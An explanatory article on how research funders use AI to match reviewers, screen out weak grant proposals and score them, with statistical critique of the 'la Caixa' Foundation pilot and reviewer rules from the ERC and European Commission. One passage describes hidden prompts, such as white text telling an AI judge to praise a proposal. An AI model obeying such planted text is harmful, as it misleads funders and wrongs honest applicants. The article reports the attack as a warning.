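When a funder rejects a good proposal, the applicant loses the whole grant. The money goes to the next proposal on the list, so science loses only the difference between the two projects, which may be small. A funder that considers only its portfolio will therefore find screening more attractive than its applicants do.

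### Matching proposals with reviewers

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses software to match proposals with the members of its evaluation panels. The software turns the title and abstract of each proposal into a vector, or list of numbers, and turns the titles and abstracts of each panel member's publications into another. In the simplest version, each number stands for one word. It rises with the word's frequency in that text and falls with the number of other texts containing it, so "capillary" counts for more than "study".

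The software then calculates the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose only three words matter: "Raynaud's", "capillary" and "asthma". A proposal has weights of 2, 1 and 0, one reviewer has 1, 1 and 0, and another has 0, 1 and 2. The first reviewer's similarity to the proposal is (2×1 + 1×1) ÷ (√5 × √2), or about 0.95. The second's is 1 ÷ (√5 × √5), or 0.20, so the first reviewer is the better match.

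Finally, the software assigns reviewers to all the proposals at once, balancing workloads and avoiding conflicts of interest, and SNSF staff check the result. To test the method, the SNSF compared the software's top five reviewers for each proposal with the reviewers its staff had chosen. It also tried SPECTER2, a language model trained on scientific papers and the citations between them, which can match texts on the same subject even when they share few words.

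| Field | Overlap with staff choices, word counts | Overlap, SPECTER2 |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 81% | 92% |
| Mathematics, natural sciences and technology | 85% | 88% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 67% | 68% |

According to *Funder experimentation with AI* (Stafford, 2026), the software succeeded on a proposal if staff had also assigned at least one of the reviewers it suggested. An overlap of 81% therefore means that the software and staff shared at least one reviewer on 81% of proposals, not that they agreed on 81% of reviewers. Some overlap would also happen by chance. If a panel had 50 members and staff assigned four of them to a proposal, five names drawn at random would include at least one of the four 35% of the time.

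Even a perfect overlap would not show that the matches were good, because the test uses the staff's choices as the right answer. The software would lose points for finding a better reviewer whom the staff had overlooked, and gain them for copying any habit the staff had of always asking the same famous professors. Overlap also does not measure whether the resulting reviews were better.

The low figures for the social sciences and humanities probably reflect limits in the data, because scholars in these fields publish more books, which the databases often omit, and more work in languages other than English. Newman-Griffis and colleagues call it a practical and political challenge for the SNSF to run a system that works much less well for one of the three areas it serves. SPECTER2, a better model, barely helped because books were still missing from the database.

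The Metascience 2025 conference provided a more informative test, because reviewers rated their own suitability for each submission. The conference had 25 people review 441 submissions, with three reviews for each, or 1,323 in total. After the programme was final, Josie Coburn and Tom Stafford used the SNSF's code to calculate similarity scores for every pairing of reviewer and submission. The scores predicted the reviewers' ratings, and Coburn and Stafford estimated that the best available matches would have improved on those the conference had used. Their answer to whether language models can help with matching is still only "maybe". People are also imperfect judges of their own expertise, and the quality of their reviews remains untested.

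The "la Caixa" Foundation has used AI to match proposals with reviewers for eight rounds, and staff check a tenth of the matches. Each year, about 20% of its reviewers say they lack expertise on a proposal they have received. Matching is still a relatively safe use of AI, because reviewers who receive a misdirected proposal can usually tell and have little reason to hide it.

### Screening out weak proposals

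The same foundation goes further than most funders by using AI to remove proposals before peer review. The process works as follows:

1. The foundation trains three language models on the full scientific text of earlier proposals and the scores that reviewers gave them, from 1 to 8. It leaves out personal data and the sections on the team's background.
2. Each model sorts the new proposals into a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023, the bottom class corresponded to scores below 5.54.
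3. If all three models put a proposal in the bottom class, two people who have served on earlier selection committees read it. The other proposals go straight to peer review.
4. If either reader has a reasonable doubt about removing the proposal, it also goes to peer review. If neither does, it is out.

The foundation runs the models on private servers, and applicants can opt out. In 2022, it piloted the process alongside its normal selection without affecting the results, so every proposal also received a full review. The models flagged 116 of the 546 proposals. The readers sent 30 of these back and confirmed the removal of the other 86. Only one of the 86 won a grant.

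About 95% of applicants get nothing, so almost any way of rejecting proposals would usually be right, and one mistake in 86 is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose that 30 of 600 proposals win grants. A random 86 would contain 4.3 winners on average. If each had an independent 5% chance of winning, there would be no winners 1.2% of the time (0.95⁸⁶) and exactly one 5.5% of the time (86 × 0.05 × 0.95⁸⁵). A lottery would therefore do at least as well as the foundation's process about 7% of the time.

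The figure depends on the assumptions behind it. It falls to about 5% with a fixed pool of 600 proposals and exactly 30 winners, and to between 3% and 4% with the pilot's actual pool of 546. The foundation funds 25 to 33 proposals a year, which moves the figure a little more in either direction. All these versions also treat winning a grant as proof of quality, which the reshuffled rankings of 2020 give reason to doubt. The pilot is suggestive, but it does not settle how often the process would reject a winner, because one case in 86 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 6%.

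None of the 30 proposals that the readers sent back reached the interviews in the real selection, so only one of all 116 flagged proposals won a grant. A random set of 116 would have contained about six winners, and one or none less than 1% of the time. The models were evidently picking out proposals with poor prospects.

The two human readers did less well in the pilot. They rescued 30 flagged proposals, all of which were later unsuccessful, and confirmed the removal of the only flagged proposal that went on to win. They also rejected an eventual winner among the 13 unflagged proposals that the foundation had mixed into the pile. The foundation relies on the readers to save excellent but unusual proposals that the models wrongly flag, and they saved none in the pilot. However, the pile contained too few winners to show that the readers are useless.

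At a workshop afterwards, some of the readers said that knowing an algorithm had flagged a proposal could prejudice them against it, much as a wrong AI suggestion misled the radiologists. The foundation replied that discarding a good proposal is a much worse mistake than sending a weak one to peer review, so readers should send a proposal to review when in doubt. They may have followed this advice, because in 2023 they sent 35 of 98 flagged proposals (36%) back to peer review, compared with 26% in the pilot. One of the 35 reached the interviews, but none won funding.

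### Why later rounds reveal less

The foundation removed 63 of 493 proposals in 2023, and its models flagged 122 of 714 in 2025, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. Because removed proposals no longer get a full review, the foundation can't tell from either round how many would have won funding. It could estimate this by secretly sending 20 randomly chosen removals a year to peer review. That would take about 60 extra reviews a year and give outcomes for 100 proposals after five years.

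Without such a check, the models could also reinforce their own mistakes. The foundation retrains them every year, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect it to use the removed proposals as further examples of weak ones, although no reviewer has scored them. If the models wrongly rejected an original idea one year, they would be more likely to reject similar ideas the next.

The main danger of training on past decisions is that the models may penalise unfamiliar ideas, because they only measure how closely a proposal resembles earlier ones that scored well or badly. Both of the winning proposals that the readers rejected in the pilot differed greatly from those that usually succeed. Before the pilot, the foundation checked its earlier evaluations for gender and geographic bias and found no evidence of either. This is reassuring, but bias against unfamiliar ideas is harder to check for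 because the application form has no field that identifies them.

Chatbots may also have changed the proposals that the models assess. The 2022 proposals were written before ChatGPT, when clumsy writing might still have indicated a hurried plan. If the models learned to rely partly on such signs, they will miss weak proposals polished by AI and may flag strong ones written without it. Annual retraining should reduce this problem, but only after applicants have changed how they write.

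Three experts review each proposal at this stage, so removing 86 proposals would have saved 258 full reviews but required 232 short readings. If a full review takes three hours and a short reading half an hour (both invented figures), the process would have saved 658 hours, or a little over three hours for each of the 200 reviewers. Many readers at the workshop doubted that the saving was worth the trouble. They suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the first screening, but the foundation rejected this because about 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature.

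The funder's own staff might be a fairer alternative to the algorithm. The Research on Research Institute is running an experiment, with UKRI as the leading participant, to test whether staff can predict which proposals are least likely to succeed. Their predictions do not affect the outcome, so every proposal still gets its normal review. If staff who skim the proposals do as well as three language models, funders could get most of the benefit without the models' bias or the difficulty of explaining their judgements.

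Algorithmic screening also needs a large programme with stable rules. The foundation could not extend the system to its innovation programme because that programme had too few past proposals and had changed its forms and criteria too often.

### Scoring proposals

Removing the weakest fifth of proposals is much easier than choosing the best twentieth. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested the harder skill on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' choice in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

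The human figure shows that informed people often disagree about research, but the model's figure is close to chance. It corresponds to about 55 of 92 pairs, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The model was also the best of several, which makes a lucky score more likely. When Sarah Wang repeated the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A score slightly below chance means little with so few pairs, since coin tosses would produce one almost half the time. But the newer models can do much that their predecessors could not, and their ability to choose between research proposals does not seem to have improved along with their other abilities.

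The test covers one young field in which experts have few results to go by, so AI might do better in a more established field such as cardiology. It also measures agreement with experts rather than whether the chosen research succeeded. A model that agreed with experts more often would not necessarily be a better judge, because it might have learned their prejudices. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues mention readability as an example. Hurried reviewers may give lower scores to people who write in a second language, and a model trained on those scores would continue to penalise them.

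AI judges have other weaknesses. The models that Bao and colleagues studied tended not to reject ideas, which is a serious fault when a funder has to turn down 19 applicants in 20. Applicants can also try to manipulate the models. According to CADE's *European Commission updates AI guidance for researchers across the European Research Area*, the May 2026 edition of the European guidelines warned of hidden prompts, which work like the prompt injection that can hijack agents. For example, an applicant could use white text on a white page to instruct a model to praise the proposal, and a human reviewer would not see it. The guidelines encourage funders to forbid such manipulation and improve their oversight of AI systems.

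An AI model can be set up to give the same proposal the same score every time, which human reviewers do not do. This consistency is sometimes cited as an advantage, but if ten funders used the same model, an idea that it undervalued would fail at all ten. Human reviewers' errors are partly independent, so an applicant who meets an unsympathetic reviewer at one funder may find a better one at the next.

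### What reviewers may do with a chatbot

Reviewers can use AI whether or not their funder has adopted it. In March 2026, the European Research Council (ERC) set out two principles for its reviewers in *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*. Reviewers must not delegate the evaluation, and they must keep proposals confidential.

| What the reviewer wants from AI | Public chatbot | Secure model on her own computer |
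|---|---|---|
| A summary to read instead of the proposal | No | No |
| An opinion on the method or novelty | No | No |
| Full paragraphs made from her own bullet points | No, if they could reveal personal data or the proposal's content | Yes, if the text adds no new judgements |
| Better grammar in her review | Yes, without personal data or parts of the proposal | Yes |
| Background on the proposal's topic | Yes, without pasting in any of the proposal | Yes |

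The ERC forbids reviewers from handing the reading of a proposal to AI, even when a secure model would keep it confidential, because it regards understanding the whole proposal as a core part of the reviewer's job. It also advises reviewers to leave their bullet points as they are, because a report's content matters more than its presentation. This is sensible, since a few blunt points from someone who has read the proposal are more useful to an applicant than pages of polished but generic text.

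Other funders have similar rules. According to ERA-LEARN's *What are the European Commission's recommendations on the use of AI tools*, the Commission allows applicants to its own programmes to use AI to prepare proposals, but does not allow expert evaluators to use it to evaluate them. When DORA brought together more than 40 funder representatives in March 2026, most of their organisations prohibited AI in scientific triage, and most barred reviewers from entering any part of an application into an AI system. The DFG, Germany's main research funder, was instead considering guidance on how reviewers could use AI safely.

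The October 2026 edition of the European guidelines has separate recommendations for funders, and the European Commission says it revised the guidance on evaluating proposals in response to the needs of the scientific community. The guidelines' four principles, which include accountability and confidentiality, also apply to reviewers. But the Commission says the recommendations translate existing expectations rather than add new requirements, and an ERC reviewer still has to follow the ERC's stricter list.

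All these rules are hard to enforce. A reviewer who runs a model on her own laptop leaves no trace the funder can see, and the funders at DORA's meetings said they relied largely on trust. They also found it increasingly hard to define AI use now that ordinary office software includes AI. A total ban may make matters worse, because it gives a reviewer who has harmlessly used AI to tidy her English a reason not to disclose it.

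A Polish company complained about how its application to the EIC Accelerator, an EU scheme that supports start-ups, was evaluated. It alleged that outside experts had used third-party AI systems in a way that made the evaluation unfair, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudsman probes risks of AI use in funding proposals evaluation*. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning AI use in evaluation of EU funding proposals* (2026) explains that in February 2026 Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, began to examine whether the safeguards were sufficient. In October she asked the Commission to strengthen accountability and transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation* (2026). Better records would protect reviewers as well as applicants. If a reviewer has to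 state what she used AI for when she submits each report, a funder can answer an accusation by pointing to that statement as well as to its own rules.

### Opting out and appealing

Applicants have to trust a process that will reject most of them. They may accept a rejection from three experts who read the proposal and disagreed with it, but may resent one that began with an algorithm, even if the algorithm was right. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues cite surveys in which researchers saw great potential for AI in science but wanted it only in a supporting role.

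The "la Caixa" Foundation discussed its plans with a group of applicants before it began, and it tells every applicant about the screening. Applicants can opt out, which gives them some control. Assuming that proposals that are opted out go straight to peer review, the screening can remove an applicant's proposal but cannot improve its score. Applicants acting only in their own interest would therefore always opt out, and those who suspected that their proposals were weak would have the most to gain. The screening saves time only while most applicants do not opt out. Funders should also hide from reviewers who has opted out, because some reviewers will take it as an admission that the proposal is weak.

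An applicant must decide whether to opt out before the decision, when she does not know whether she needs to, whereas an appeal comes afterwards. In 2024, applicants whom the foundation had screened out could not contest the decision or resubmit with the readers' feedback, and this was the major concern of Carbonell Cortés and colleagues. The foundation's ordinary peer review offered no appeal either, but Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argued that screening is different because the readers assess proposals only superficially and have an incentive to agree with the algorithm.

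An applicant would need reasons to appeal a decision, but the models' predictions do not come with reasons in the normal sense. The foundation can calculate how a proposal's predicted quality changes when one section is left out. Leaving out the section on ethical and social issues improved the prediction for one proposal. A reviewer might have said that the section ignored patients' privacy, which the applicant could fix or dispute. From the calculation, she can learn only that the section lowered her proposal's predicted quality, and the easiest conclusion is that she should write less about ethics next time.

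The two human readers should therefore write down their own reasons, in a sentence or two, before the foundation removes a proposal. An applicant who disagreed could then ask for one full review by an expert who did not know that the models had flagged the proposal. This would not be expensive. If all 63 applicants the foundation removed in 2023 had appealed, it would have needed 63 reviews, a third of the 189 it would have needed without screening.
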